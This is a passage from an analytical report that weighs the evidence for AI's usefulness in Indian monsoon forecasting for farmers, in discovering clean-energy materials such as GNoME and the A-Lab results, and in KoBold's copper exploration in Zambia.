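The 2025 season was a good test because it was unusual. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stopped moving north on 29 May for more than two weeks. A farmer who heard about the early arrival might well have sown too soon. Using weather data from 20 May, both AI models predicted the pause. Over the season, the blend's Brier score was about 20% better than the calendar's.

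But some forecasts came too late. The programme divided its territory into squares roughly 200 km across and sent forecasts to 28 of them. In seven, the rains had begun before the first message went out. In five others, a message arrived one to three days after the rains began. Aitken and colleagues left these forecasts out of their accuracy figures, which is reasonable when judging a model, but the messages were of little use to farmers in those squares.

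### What the surveys can show

The government ran the 2025 programme as a pilot in parts of 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. Government surveys afterwards found that 31 to 52% of farmers had changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts.

This is weak evidence of the programme's effect. Farmers adjust their plans to the rains every year, and the surveys had no comparison group to show how many would have done so without the programme. Some may also have told the government what they thought it wanted to hear.

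Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should look at farmers' decisions rather than their harvests. A harvest depends on much besides the forecast, and a cautious farmer may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. If farmers understand an accurate forecast and act differently because of it, it has given them information they value. But surveys without a comparison group cannot establish that farmers acted differently because of the forecast.

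### The trial in Telangana

Burlig and colleagues ran a randomised trial to measure how monsoon forecasts affect farmers. In 2022 they chose 250 villages with little irrigation in the southern state of Telangana. They offered a monsoon forecast in 100 villages, insurance against a late monsoon in 50, and nothing in the 100 comparison villages. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports a sample of 497 households in the forecast villages and 495 in the comparison villages.

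The forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon about 40 days ahead. This was good news for some farmers and bad news for others, depending on what they had been expecting, so the researchers had asked them all beforehand.

| Farmer had expected | Effect on land planted | Effect on farm profit, without flood-hit farmers |
|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | 22% less | $341 lower |
| An average monsoon | No change | No change |
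| A late monsoon | 21% more | $493 higher |

Farmers who had expected a late monsoon were also 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. The two groups responded in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is strong evidence that a forecast changes what people plant.

The evidence on income is much weaker. Floods hit many of the villages in July, and across the whole sample, farmers who planted more did not make more profit. The profit figures in the table exclude farmers affected by the floods and are still imprecise. Farmers who had expected an early monsoon had lower profits, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that accurate information helps everyone. Some of them may have put their effort into other businesses, where the estimated gain was $80, but this figure could easily be due to chance.

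Food consumption per person was 7% higher in the forecast villages, which is the best sign that people there were better off. It was worth $13.22 a month in the comparison villages, so the gain was about 93 cents a month. A combined measure of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. That is slightly more than half the effect another study found for a large irrigation scheme.

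The forecast Burlig and colleagues used came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, not from an AI weather model. The institute's method, first described in 2016, searches climate data from the preceding months for statistical "tipping points" that signal when the rains will begin in a particular place. When applied to the years 1965 to 2015, it predicted the start of the rains to within a week about 73% of the time. It had also been right in each of the ten years before the trial. If its true accuracy is 73%, the chance of ten correct forecasts in a row is about 4%, so either the method had improved or the run was luck.

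The best evidence that monsoon forecasts help farmers comes from a forecast made with older statistical methods, but that doesn't make AI redundant. The Potsdam method works particularly well in Telangana, while the AI blend covered parts of 13 states and updated its probabilities every week. Nobody has compared the two on the same farms.

### A hundred dollars for every dollar

The economist Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate, said that AI weather forecasts were likely to generate "more than $100 for farmers for each dollar invested by the government". The university institute and Precision Development published the claim without a calculation. Kremer co-founded Precision Development and co-wrote both studies of the AI forecasts, so he is not a neutral judge.

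The claim is plausible, mainly because text messages are cheap. Suppose the programme costs five cents per farmer. A return of 100 to 1 then requires an average gain of $5, or $50 per user if only one farmer in ten uses the forecast. In Telangana the extra food alone was worth $4.65 a month to a family of five, which would add up to $5 in about five weeks. But those farmers heard the forecast in person from people working with a research institute well known in the area. They also lived in villages chosen for their lack of irrigation. A text message to an average Indian farmer would probably achieve less.

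Even if the ratio is right, the total gain may be modest. At five cents each, forecasts for 38 million farmers would cost $1.9 million and bring in $190 million, or only $5 per farmer. The ratio also includes the whole value of having a forecast, not just what AI adds, although a statistical method might have given some farmers much the same warning.

### The drought of 2026

The IMD launched its own AI system in May 2026. It combines AI with physics-based models and issues forecasts every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead, for each block (a subdivision of a district). Its criterion, like that of the 2025 programme, is five days of rain without a long dry spell in the following 30 days, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026). The minister who launched it put its error at around four days, but that figure predates the system's first season and so does not measure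 its performance in 2026.

The monsoon that followed came in an El Niño year, when warm water in the tropical Pacific tends to weaken the rains. The IMD's separate forecast for Kerala predicted an arrival by 26 May, five days early (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*), but the rains were late (Sangomla, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India’s rain season begins under El Niño*). Its forecast of the season's total rainfall was more accurate. In April the IMD predicted 92% of the long-term average, and it later lowered this to 90% (IANS, 2026, *IMD forecast of El Nino helped govt prepare for weak monsoon*). The season ended 13% below normal, a mild drought (Sharma, 2026, *Monsoon-2026*).

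The government had been warned, but planting still fell for lack of rain. By early July farmers had planted 35.1 million hectares, 15% less than a year earlier, according to The Pioneer's *Monsoon rains to pick up in July, boost kharif crop sowing* (2026). The agriculture minister advised them to switch to crops that grow quickly and need less water, such as maize, pearl millet and mung beans. Officials also kept a national seed reserve and promoted cheap loans and crop insurance, all of which farmers need before they can act on a forecast. Saha and colleagues name limited irrigation and weak local advice among the main threats to farmers who depend on rain, and better forecasting could help only with the advice.

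### Would better forecasts end hunger?

The UN's food agencies estimated in their 2025 report that about 673 million people, 8.2% of the world's population, went hungry in 2024. In recent reports, they name war, extreme weather and economic downturns as the main causes, made worse by inequality and unaffordable food.

Monsoon forecasts can reduce the harm from bad weather but not eliminate it. If a three-week delay in the monsoon reduces the rice harvest by 2 to 3.4%, even a perfect forecast would prevent only some of that loss, because the growing season would still be short. Forecasts also don't help families cut off from food by war.

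Forecasts don't necessarily increase the harvest. In Telangana, some farmers planted a fifth less land, and others grew more cash crops, which may mean cotton rather than food. Yet people in the forecast villages ate better. The most likely reason is that they wasted less money on the wrong crops and so had more to spend. This fits Amartya Sen's work on famines, which argued that people can starve when food is available because they can't afford it.

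A larger harvest would not end hunger by itself, as Bombay's malnourished schoolchildren showed, and the lower prices it brings can hurt the farmers who sell the food. Forecasts are worth sending because they can make poor farmers a little less poor at very low cost, but most of the world's hungry people would still need higher incomes, cheaper food or an end to a war.

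## AI in the search for new clean-energy materials

The boldest claim for advanced AI is that the world needs new inventions to reach its climate goals, and that only advanced AI can deliver them in time. The venture capitalist Coyne (2026) wrote in *CuspAI* that cheaper carbon capture and better batteries are "stuck waiting on materials nobody has discovered yet". His firm had just co-led an investment in a company that uses AI to look for such materials.

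Demis Hassabis's "perfect battery" and the carbon removal Dario Amodei hopes for are inventions of this kind. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis also named fusion, "optimal batteries" and new superconductors. Fortune (2026) quotes him predicting a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years. But he told TIME only that AI would *help* with climate change. Coyne's version comes closer to a claim that AI is necessary, but it holds only if the goals depend on undiscovered materials and AI can get them into use much sooner than people could without it.

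### How much of net zero depends on new technology

The best-known evidence for the first condition comes from the IEA. In its 2021 roadmap to net-zero emissions, nearly half of the emissions cuts needed in 2050 come from technologies that were not yet on the market. In the 2023 update, the share is around 35%.

The 35% is still a large share, but it includes technologies that have already been invented and need engineering and money to reach the market. The IEA's examples of progress between the two roadmaps are sodium-ion batteries, which a manufacturer was about to sell, and solid oxide electrolysers, which make hydrogen from steam and were in commercial-scale demonstrations. Chemists had understood both for decades. The IEA does not say how much of the 35% depends on materials that nobody has found yet.

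The share also fell by more than ten percentage points in two years, before general-purpose AI models could do much research. It comes from a single scenario, which the IEA calls "a pathway, but not the only one". In the same scenario, technologies already available provide more than 80% of the emissions cuts for 2030. The IEA's *Rapid progress of key clean energy technologies* places the greatest need for innovation in heavy industry and long-distance transport.

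### From a predicted crystal to a factory

A new material has to pass through several stages before it affects emissions, and AI speeds up some of them far more than others.

| Stage | What people need to find out | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Will the atoms stay in this arrangement? | Screen millions of candidates |
| Synthesis | Which ingredients and furnace conditions produce it? | Suggest recipes and run robots |
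| Performance | Does it work in a device, and for how many years? | Predict some properties, but not replace long tests |
| Scale-up | Can a plant make tonnes of it cheaply and consistently? | Tune the process once there are data |
| Factory | Who will pay for it, permit it and buy the product? | Very little directly |

The total time depends on every stage:

total time = sum over all stages of (usual time ÷ speed-up)

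Suppose the stages usually take 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3 years, for a total of 15. If AI makes the first stage a hundred times faster, the total is still about 12 years. If it makes the first three stages ten times faster, the total falls below 8. A project that began in 2027 would open its first factory in about 2035 instead of 2042, and the product would have 15 years to spread before 2050 instead of 8. The case for AI therefore depends heavily on whether it can speed up making and testing as well as prediction. The IEA's *Artificial intelligence* says new energy technologies often take decades to reach the market. It also reports that only 2% of the equity raised by energy start-ups has gone to companies whose offer involves AI. For both reasons, a shortage of finished products is weak evidence against the approach.

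### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

A crystal is stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. Suppose a new compound has equal amounts of elements A and B, and forming it releases 300 milli-electronvolts (meV) of energy per atom. Two known compounds, A₃B and AB₃, release 280 and 260. An equal mixture of A₃B and AB₃ contains the same atoms as the new compound but releases only 270 on average, so the new compound is stable by 30 meV per atom.

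Researchers usually calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) puts DFT's typical errors at tens of meV per atom. Most compounds are stable by about the same margin, so an error could easily change whether the compound of A and B is predicted to be stable.

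*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, November 2023) describes GNoME, a set of neural networks that estimate a crystal's energy much faster than density functional theory (DFT) can. The team, at Google, generated candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. They used GNoME to pick out those that looked stable, checked the picks with DFT, and trained the networks again on the results. The share of picks that passed the check rose from less than 6% at the start to more than 80% after six rounds.

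The search produced 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in the existing databases. Many were less stable than other new ones, and removing those left 381,000, up from about 48,000 known before. The final list included 528 promising lithium conductors for batteries, 25 times as many as an earlier search had found.

Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals, which is good evidence that some of the predictions are right. These matches do not give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the other predicted crystals. They also show that chemists were finding hundreds of these compounds without GNoME. A few months later, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined the predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

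### The A-Lab and what counts as new

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published on the same day as the GNoME paper, describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Software trained on published recipes chooses the ingredients and the temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them and take X-ray measurements, which other programs interpret. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, an algorithm proposes another recipe. The team originally reported making 41 new compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days.

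Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the X-ray data for those compounds and two more made with human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. About two-thirds were probably known compounds in a *disordered* form, in which two elements share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had given each element its own positions. In a separate check, *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* found close matches for all 43 in an existing database in a few seconds.

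DFT tends to miss disorder because it usually describes a crystal at absolute zero, while chemists make crystals in furnaces, where heat favours random arrangements. For two elements that share a position equally, the advantage of disorder is:

energy advantage per shared position = temperature × k × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.086 meV per degree. At 1,000 °C, or 1,273 degrees above absolute zero, the advantage is about 76 meV. If half the atoms sit in shared positions, it averages 38 meV per atom, enough to exceed the 30 meV in the earlier example if the competing form is disordered. This matters for clean energy because a disordered crystal can conduct electricity or absorb light differently from the one the computer modelled.

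The A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later explained in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They count disordered versions as successes, and after checking the X-ray patterns by hand they put the total at 36 successes out of 57. Leeman and colleagues also praised the robots, so the two sides disagree more about the laboratory's findings than about its capabilities.

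Its speed of about two compounds a day is impressive, but only 30% of its 353 recipes worked. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 compounds it failed to make. Staff obtained two more compounds by grinding the powders again and heating them further. Automation alone has disappointed before. According to *Chemical Synthesis and Materials Discovery* (2022), companies such as Symyx in California began making materials in large batches in the 1990s, but this had little visible effect on the number of new materials.

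### What laboratories have made since

In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues published a stricter test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 metallic compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so, and tried to make them by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc. Six formed a structure that at least one database had predicted, including three compounds nobody had reported before. Ten came out disordered, and most of the rest broke up into mixtures of other compounds.

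All three new compounds contain platinum, and the team did not choose them for energy uses. Some of the compounds that failed to form by arc melting, which is quick and cheap, might form by a slower method. Better software for filtering candidates would also help, since none of the compounds that a machine-learning model rated as more likely than not to be disordered formed as predicted. But this filter would not have caught every failure, because several compounds rated near zero also failed.

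The share of predicted compounds that can be made varies widely between chemical families. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed, in a family that chemists understand well. Another team tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) used AI to select candidates that looked easy to make. Seven of 16 formed, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues, but six of the seven had been reported before.

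Some of the best recent examples of AI-predicted materials that people have made and measured are superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. Zhao Guangli's Chinese-language report *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (2026) describes ElementsClaw, an AI agent from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, Renmin University and Alibaba's research institute. It screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of processor time and proposed 68,000 possible superconductors. The team made four new ones and confirmed that they superconduct. The AI had designed one of the four from scratch and found another by correcting a wrong structure in a database. Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors, unlocking process that could yield thousands more* (2026) reports two more superconductors found with machine learning.

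The best of the four ElementsClaw superconductors works only within 6.5°C of absolute zero. Engineers already use a niobium–titanium alloy that works at slightly higher temperatures, so none of the four will improve a power grid. They do show that the method can find real materials with a predicted property, something the A-Lab had not attempted.

Synthesis may soon become much faster. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced plans for an automated laboratory in Britain that would make and examine hundreds of materials a day. Trying each of GNoME's 381,000 crystals once would take about 50 years at the A-Lab's pace of 21 recipes a day, but about three and a half years at 300 a day.

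### What a research agent can do in 2026

The disappointments of 2023 are a poor guide to what AI can do now. In 2026 teams of AI agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They also proved that the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow, with a smooth outside force, can break down in finite time. Pires and colleagues mention both results and add that the best models now, on average, beat human experts at chemistry questions and can write, run and debug a DFT calculation unaided.

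For their own experiment, they gave the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5 access to a decade of their group's work, including a database of about 15 million calculations and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions between stable compounds. They asked it for a solar-cell material that was cheap, non-toxic, possible to make and not yet tried in a cell, and left it to work alone.

The agent first chose a compound of strontium, tin and sulfur. The reaction table showed that making it from the obvious ingredients would release only 6 meV per atom, so the agent rejected it because heat would probably produce a disordered alloy instead. Overlooking this kind of disorder had undermined the A-Lab's claims. The agent then settled on Sr₂ZnP₂ and used one of the group's narrow models to predict how the material would absorb light. A full calculation later agreed with the prediction to within the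 model's expected error. The whole search took 4 minutes and 20 seconds.

The same model with only web search proposed materials that the literature already discusses. The agent's advantage therefore came from combining general reasoning with data and narrow models that specialists had built, so the experiment supports using general-purpose models to get more out of such tools. The experiment was run only once, and nobody has made the proposed solar cell. Chemists had made Sr₂ZnP₂ once, in 2011, with half the zinc positions empty, and the agent found no measurement of how it absorbs light.

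An earlier comparison, Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, found the same weakness in synthesis. It asked seven language models to find insulating materials for computer chips. All seven found new materials by calculation, but only one of those materials had a plausible recipe. Several more capable models have come out since. Recipes are hard to calculate from energies alone. When Pires and colleagues ranked reactions by how much energy they release, the ranking did worse than chance at picking the ingredients chemists use, because the most energetic reactions often need chemicals that nobody handles in air.

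Pires and colleagues explain why AI's progress in mathematics doesn't carry over directly to materials research. A computer can check each step of a proof, but checking a synthesis takes a laboratory and often weeks of work. A more capable model could still save years by choosing better experiments, even if it can't speed up any single experiment.

### How solar panels and batteries became cheap

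Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, the two great successes of clean energy, did not depend on a stream of new materials. Most solar panels still use silicon, as the first practical cell did in 1954, and lithium-ion batteries have been on sale since 1991. The IEA reported in 2023 that the costs of solar panels, wind turbines, heat pumps and batteries had fallen by close to 80%. In its net-zero scenario, solar panels and electric vehicles provide a third of the emissions cuts to 2030.

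Much of the fall in cost came from making more of the same thing. Economists describe this with a *learning curve*, in which cost drops by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20%:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × 0.8ⁿ

After ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, the cost is 11% of what it was. A discovery that cuts the cost by 10% once lowers it about as much as half a doubling does.

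The formula makes volume look like the only cause of falling prices because it leaves out research, which continued throughout, and the effect of lower panel prices on sales. New materials sometimes mattered greatly. Lithium iron phosphate, which chemists proposed for batteries in 1997, lets carmakers do without nickel and cobalt, but it took about two decades to become common in cars.

A better material would hardly affect some of the limits on solar power today, because even cheaper panels would still need to be connected to the grid. The IEA's scenario requires about 2 million kilometres of new power lines every year to 2030. Building a grid connection can take more than a decade, and getting permits is particularly slow.

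### Batteries

Deployment is now the main constraint on batteries for cars and for storing solar power overnight. The IEA found in 2023 that announced battery factories, if all were built, would meet 2030 demand in its net-zero scenario. The supply of minerals for those batteries is a separate problem.

For storage that can last through a dark, windless week, a discovery could matter more than another factory. In the earlier example, batteries at $110 per kilowatt-hour of capacity added more than $7 to the cost of each kilowatt-hour used in such a week. To add just 10 cents, they would have to cost $1.50 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, which is less than the raw materials in a lithium cell cost. Reaching that price would take a very different kind of battery, though firm power plants could cover the week instead.

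Long-distance transport also needs better batteries. Researchers hope that replacing the liquid electrolyte in lithium batteries with a solid will let them store more energy safely. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) attributes slow progress to scattered data, simulations that don't transfer well from one material to another, and slow experiments. AI can help with all three. In *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research* (2026), AI agents designed solid lithium conductors from start to finish, although the conductivity estimates come from short simulations meant for screening. A battery maker would still have to charge and discharge real cells for months or years to learn how they age.

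### Carbon capture

The IEA wrote that the history of carbon capture "has largely been one of underperformance". In 2023, most announced projects still lacked a final investment decision, and the IEA said they needed policies to create demand. Solar companies can sell their electricity, but few people will pay to have carbon dioxide buried unless a government rewards or requires it.

New materials could make capture much cheaper. Carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.042% of the air, and physics sets a minimum for the energy needed to separate it:

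minimum energy per mole = R × temperature × ln(1 ÷ share of CO₂ in the air)

R is the gas constant, 8.3 joules per mole per degree. At room temperature, the result is about 19 kilojoules per mole, or 120 kilowatt-hours for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Today's machines use many times more than that, so they could improve a lot, but no material can get below the minimum. The IEA estimates that if countries are slow to cut emissions, the world would have to remove nearly 5 billion tonnes a year in the second half of the century to get back to 1.5°C. Even perfect machines would need about 600 terawatt-hours a year for that, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

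Cost is therefore the main limit on carbon capture, but a discovery could lower it. At $500 a tonne, removing 5 billion tonnes a year would cost $2.5 trillion annually, which governments are very unlikely to pay. At $50 a tonne, it would cost $250 billion, which a group of rich countries might possibly agree to share. This is the strongest case for Schmidt's bet. But governments would still have to pay for something that brings them no direct income, and nobody has shown that the cost can fall tenfold, with or without AI.

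### Fusion

Fusion also requires knowledge that engineers don't yet have. They still have to control a plasma hotter than the Sun's core for long periods, and they need reactor walls that can survive years of neutron bombardment. Hassabis calls fusion "the holy grail" in an interview transcript published by Versolexis, and Fortune (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's partnership with the British government includes fusion. AI could help to control the plasma and choose materials for the walls, but those materials would still need long exposure to neutrons before anyone could trust them.

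A working fusion design would face the obstacles that limited nuclear fission, where even France's reactors became more expensive as the country built more of them. Suppose AI helps engineers finish a design by 2035, and the first one-gigawatt plant opens in 2040. If total capacity doubles every two years after that, the world will have 32 gigawatts of fusion power in 2050, less than a tenth of its fission capacity in 2024, and about 1,000 gigawatts by 2060. On that schedule, fusion could supply a great deal of energy later in the century, but nearly all the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would have to come from other technologies.

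## AI in the search for copper and other minerals

Clean energy will need a lot of metal even if laboratories discover no new materials. Copper carries electricity through power lines, motors and transformers. Lithium and nickel go into batteries, and rare earths go into the strong magnets of electric cars and many wind turbines. The best-known company using AI to look for such metals is KoBold Metals, a Californian firm founded in 2018 with backing from funds set up by Bill Gates and Sam Altman. Other companies had drilled the huge copper deposit at Mingomba in Zambia before KoBold arrived, though news reports often credit KoBold's AI with finding it.

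### How much metal the world may lack

Lithium demand has grown by about 25% a year over the past two years, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). If governments keep their present policies, the IEA expects lithium demand to more than triple by 2040 and demand for nickel, graphite and rare earths to grow by 50 to 90%. Copper use would rise by about 7 million tonnes, from almost 28 million tonnes in 2025.

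The agency compares these needs with the expected output of existing and announced mines. On that basis, it projects a 25% shortfall in copper supply in 2035, down from the 30% it projected a year earlier. The projected lithium gap has also narrowed, from 40% in the 2025 edition, as reported by BEST Magazine. Nickel has only a slight gap, which early-stage projects could close.

Finding more ore would do little to solve some mineral supply problems. The IEA estimates that known lithium resources are about 19 times what the world would use between 2026 and 2040 under current policies. Cobalt is heading for a shortfall of more than 25% because the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest producer, has limited exports. The problem with rare earths is that refining is concentrated in China, which did 85% of it in 2025. Outside China, planned refineries could process only about two-thirds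 of expected mine output in 2035, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security* (2026).

The case for better exploration is strongest for copper. The trade-press article *Acid test* reports the agency's findings that average ore grades have fallen 40% since 1991, and that only 5% of the copper deposits found in the past 35 years were discovered in the last decade.

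### What geologists knew about Mingomba

In *Mingomba*, the mining lawyer Kevin Lester traces the site's history to the 1960s, when Anglo American sank a shaft nearby that soon flooded. Another company drilled into the present deposit in the late 1990s. Between 2019 and 2021, the geologists Jon Stacey and Elijah Mwelwa drilled four holes deeper than 1,500 metres on a small budget.

In 2020 the owner, Lubambe Copper Mine, announced 135 million tonnes of ore containing 3.65% copper. It planned to start building a mine in 2023 and open it around 2028, according to Mining Weekly's *Lubambe Copper advancing new Zambian copper mine*.

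KoBold announced its investment in a December 2022 press release, reprinted in TechTrends' *Kobold Investing $150 Million To Explore Zambian Copper Using AI*. It put the deposit at 247 million tonnes with 3.64% copper and said earlier exploration had defined this amount. Some parts had grades of 5% or more. Lester attributes the larger estimate to KoBold, which may have reinterpreted the old data before it bought its stake. But the estimate cannot have come from holes KoBold drilled as an owner. Lester adds that no independent expert has published a report certifying the estimate, although The New York Times saw a private assessment that supported its scale.

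The Zambian publication Financial Insight investigated KoBold's reported copper discovery and concluded that the company had worked out the size and shape of ore that people already knew about, partly from decades-old surveys. It blamed the confusion on headlines rather than on KoBold. The story had spread in February 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that KoBold had "discovered a massive copper deposit". That July, a New York Times article in The Japan Times (2024) described data crunchers in California watching the copper come into focus on their screens.

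A narrower claim may be true. Mining Weekly's *KoBold starts work on Zambian copper mine* (2026) reports that KoBold found a previously unknown, highly concentrated body of copper after buying the project.

### What KoBold has drilled and built

Of the $150 million, $115 million went to the owners of the neighbouring Lubambe mine and $35 million to exploration, according to Mining Technology. Lubambe needed the money. *Lubambe Copper Mines Limited Extract from 2023 Annual Report*, by its state-backed shareholder ZCCM-IH, reports that the mine restructured its debts and produced about a third less copper than planned.

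Drilling at KoBold Metals' Mingomba copper project in Zambia reached 100,000 metres in July 2025 (*Mingomba Mining Celebrates 100,000 Meters Drilled*) and had passed 120,000 metres two months later (Lusaka Times, 2025). KoBold, which has never built a mine, broke ground on 29 April 2026, but it still needed permits and did not expect to start sinking the shaft until early 2027. It aims to produce copper there in the early 2030s (*KoBold Metals targets early-2030s copper output at Zambia project*). The mine will cost more than $2.3 billion and reach about 1,700 metres below the surface, in an area with some of the world's wettest underground mines.

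KoBold plans to produce more than 300,000 tonnes of copper a year, nearly twice the 160,000 tonnes the previous owner planned, but to start a few years later. Without KoBold, Zambia might have had a smaller mine sooner if Lubambe could have raised the money, but its debts make that doubtful. KoBold brought capital and a very large drilling programme as well as software, and the results so far do not show how much the software contributed.

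### Predicting ore between the drill holes

A drill hole shows exactly what is in a narrow column of rock, while surveys from the surface or the air cover far more ground but measure the rock less directly. Magnetic surveys detect rocks rich in certain iron minerals, and electrical surveys can detect the sulphides that contain much of the world's copper. An exploration model learns which combinations of rock type, survey readings and position occur with copper at drilled sites, then predicts where else copper may be.

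Veshchezerova, Barashov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction*, combined drilling data with electrical surveys to predict copper at Kogodai, a prospect in Kazakhstan with 45 drill holes and 35 trenches. They averaged the copper measurements over 10-metre lengths to match the coarser electrical surveys, and trained a neural network to predict copper and electrical properties together throughout the rock. They then sampled many versions of the network. The prediction was uncertain where the versions disagreed, so another hole would be most informative there.

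The network reproduced all four known copper zones in the surveyed area without being given their boundaries. But it was trained on data from holes drilled in those zones, so this was a check against existing knowledge rather than a discovery. Its new targets still need to be drilled to see whether they contain copper.

The network flagged about 75% of the blocks that drilling showed to contain ore and 9% of those that did not. If one block in 100 contained ore, the network would correctly flag 75 of every 10,000 blocks and wrongly flag 891. About 8% of its targets would then contain ore, roughly eight times the rate from drilling at random, but most holes would still find none.

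Published accuracy figures can also be too high. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) warns that researchers often split their samples randomly into training and test sets. Neighbouring samples tend to be alike, so a model can do well in the test by copying the nearest training sample. Testing the model on a whole area left out of training would be fairer, because explorers need predictions for ground that nobody has drilled.

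### Choosing the next hole

KoBold says it uses its models to predict where copper is and to decide where to drill. *Intelligent prospector v2.0* (Mern, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method. Geologists first write down several explanations of how the copper got there, and the program updates the odds of each after every hole. The team behind the paper includes KoBold's chief executive, Kurt House, and researchers at Stanford University.

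Suppose two explanations seem equally likely, and a hole at one spot has an 80% chance of hitting thick ore if the first is right but only 20% if the second is. If the hole hits thick ore:

probability of the first explanation = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

At another spot, both explanations might give a 90% chance of ore. A small company that needs good news for its investors would drill there, but the result could not help it choose between the explanations. The program plans several holes ahead, weighing the information each would provide against its cost.

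Mern and colleagues tested the method on 17 simulated deposits. It judged whether a mine would be profitable as well as a fixed grid of 36 holes did, with fewer than half as many holes. A geologist who chose each hole based on the results of the last would be harder to beat than a grid. The method also depends on the explanations people supply. When the team left out the correct one, the program abandoned a very profitable deposit.

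They added a safeguard that compares every explanation with random noise. If noise fits the drilling results better than any of them, all the explanations are probably wrong and geologists need new ones. In 2024 the team wrote that no AI could invent new explanations. A general-purpose model of 2026 could certainly propose some, which is one way advanced AI might improve on the narrow models used so far. Only drilling would show whether its explanations were better than a geologist's.

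### Discoveries per dollar

The fairest way to judge an exploration method is to compare the number of worthwhile deposits it finds per dollar spent, counting the failures, with that of ordinary exploration in similar ground. KoBold hoped to raise discovery rates 20-fold, according to Mining for Zambia (2023). In a 2022 press release, the company claimed "material improvements over conventional exploration methods" in the field but gave no figures. The comparison its researchers published used only simulated deposits, and they said they could not disclose how they had applied the method at Mingomba. They also noted that the industry has little record of how often AI-generated maps lead to discoveries.

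One discovery would not show that KoBold's AI works better than ordinary methods. The company had more than 50 exploration properties in 2022. If ordinary methods find a worthwhile deposit on one property in 100, a company using them on 50 properties has about a 40% chance of at least one discovery. If AI raised the success rate 20-fold, to one property in five, the same 50 properties should produce about ten discoveries. Mingomba would not count as one of them, because others had found it before KoBold bought it.

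*GeoCFM* (2026) notes that the industry's discovery rate for significant deposits has fallen since the late 2000s despite progress in machine learning. Explorers have already found most of the deposits that reach the surface and now have to look deeper, so the decline does not show that the models are useless.

### Seventeen years to a mine

Even a real discovery takes about 17 years to become a working mine, according to the IEA figure in *Acid test*. That time covers further exploration, engineering studies, permits, finance and construction, in proportions that vary by mine. As with new materials, speeding up one stage does not shorten the others.

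If drilling and studies took seven of the 17 years, permits and finance five, and construction five, using AI to halve the first stage would cut the total to 13.5 years, a saving of about a fifth. Even if that stage took 12 years, halving it would leave 11 in total, and a deposit discovered in 2027 would open in 2038. The 17 years begin at discovery, so using AI to find a deposit sooner would start them earlier but not shorten them.

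Deposits that AI discovers from now on are therefore very unlikely to help close the copper gap projected for 2035. AI could help sooner at known deposits like Mingomba, but other constraints matter more there. Peru's government revoked the permit for one large copper project in April 2026 and restored it 11 days later. Lawsuits are delaying another large project in the United States. Accidents and other disruptions reduced world copper production by 1.5 million tonnes in 2025, five times Mingomba's planned annual output.

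Copper production in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which shares Zambia's geology, rose from about 1 million tonnes in 2010 to more than 3 million in 2024. Lester credits a better investment climate. Zambia aims to raise its own production from 890,000 tonnes in 2025 to 3 million by 2031. Peyper (2026) writes in *Zambia's 3m ton copper target remains a tall order* that this will take unprecedented growth and massive amounts of capital.

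Exploration matters more for the 2040s. The IEA expects the world to need an extra 7 million tonnes of copper a year by 2040. Producing that much would take 23 mines the size of Mingomba, and demand will probably keep growing after that. If the remaining deposits are deep and hard to find, better models could make a considerable difference to the price of copper.

### Using less and paying more

As copper ran short, its price would rise until some people used less and others opened mines or collected more scrap. A projected gap of 25% therefore does not mean that a quarter of buyers will find no copper.

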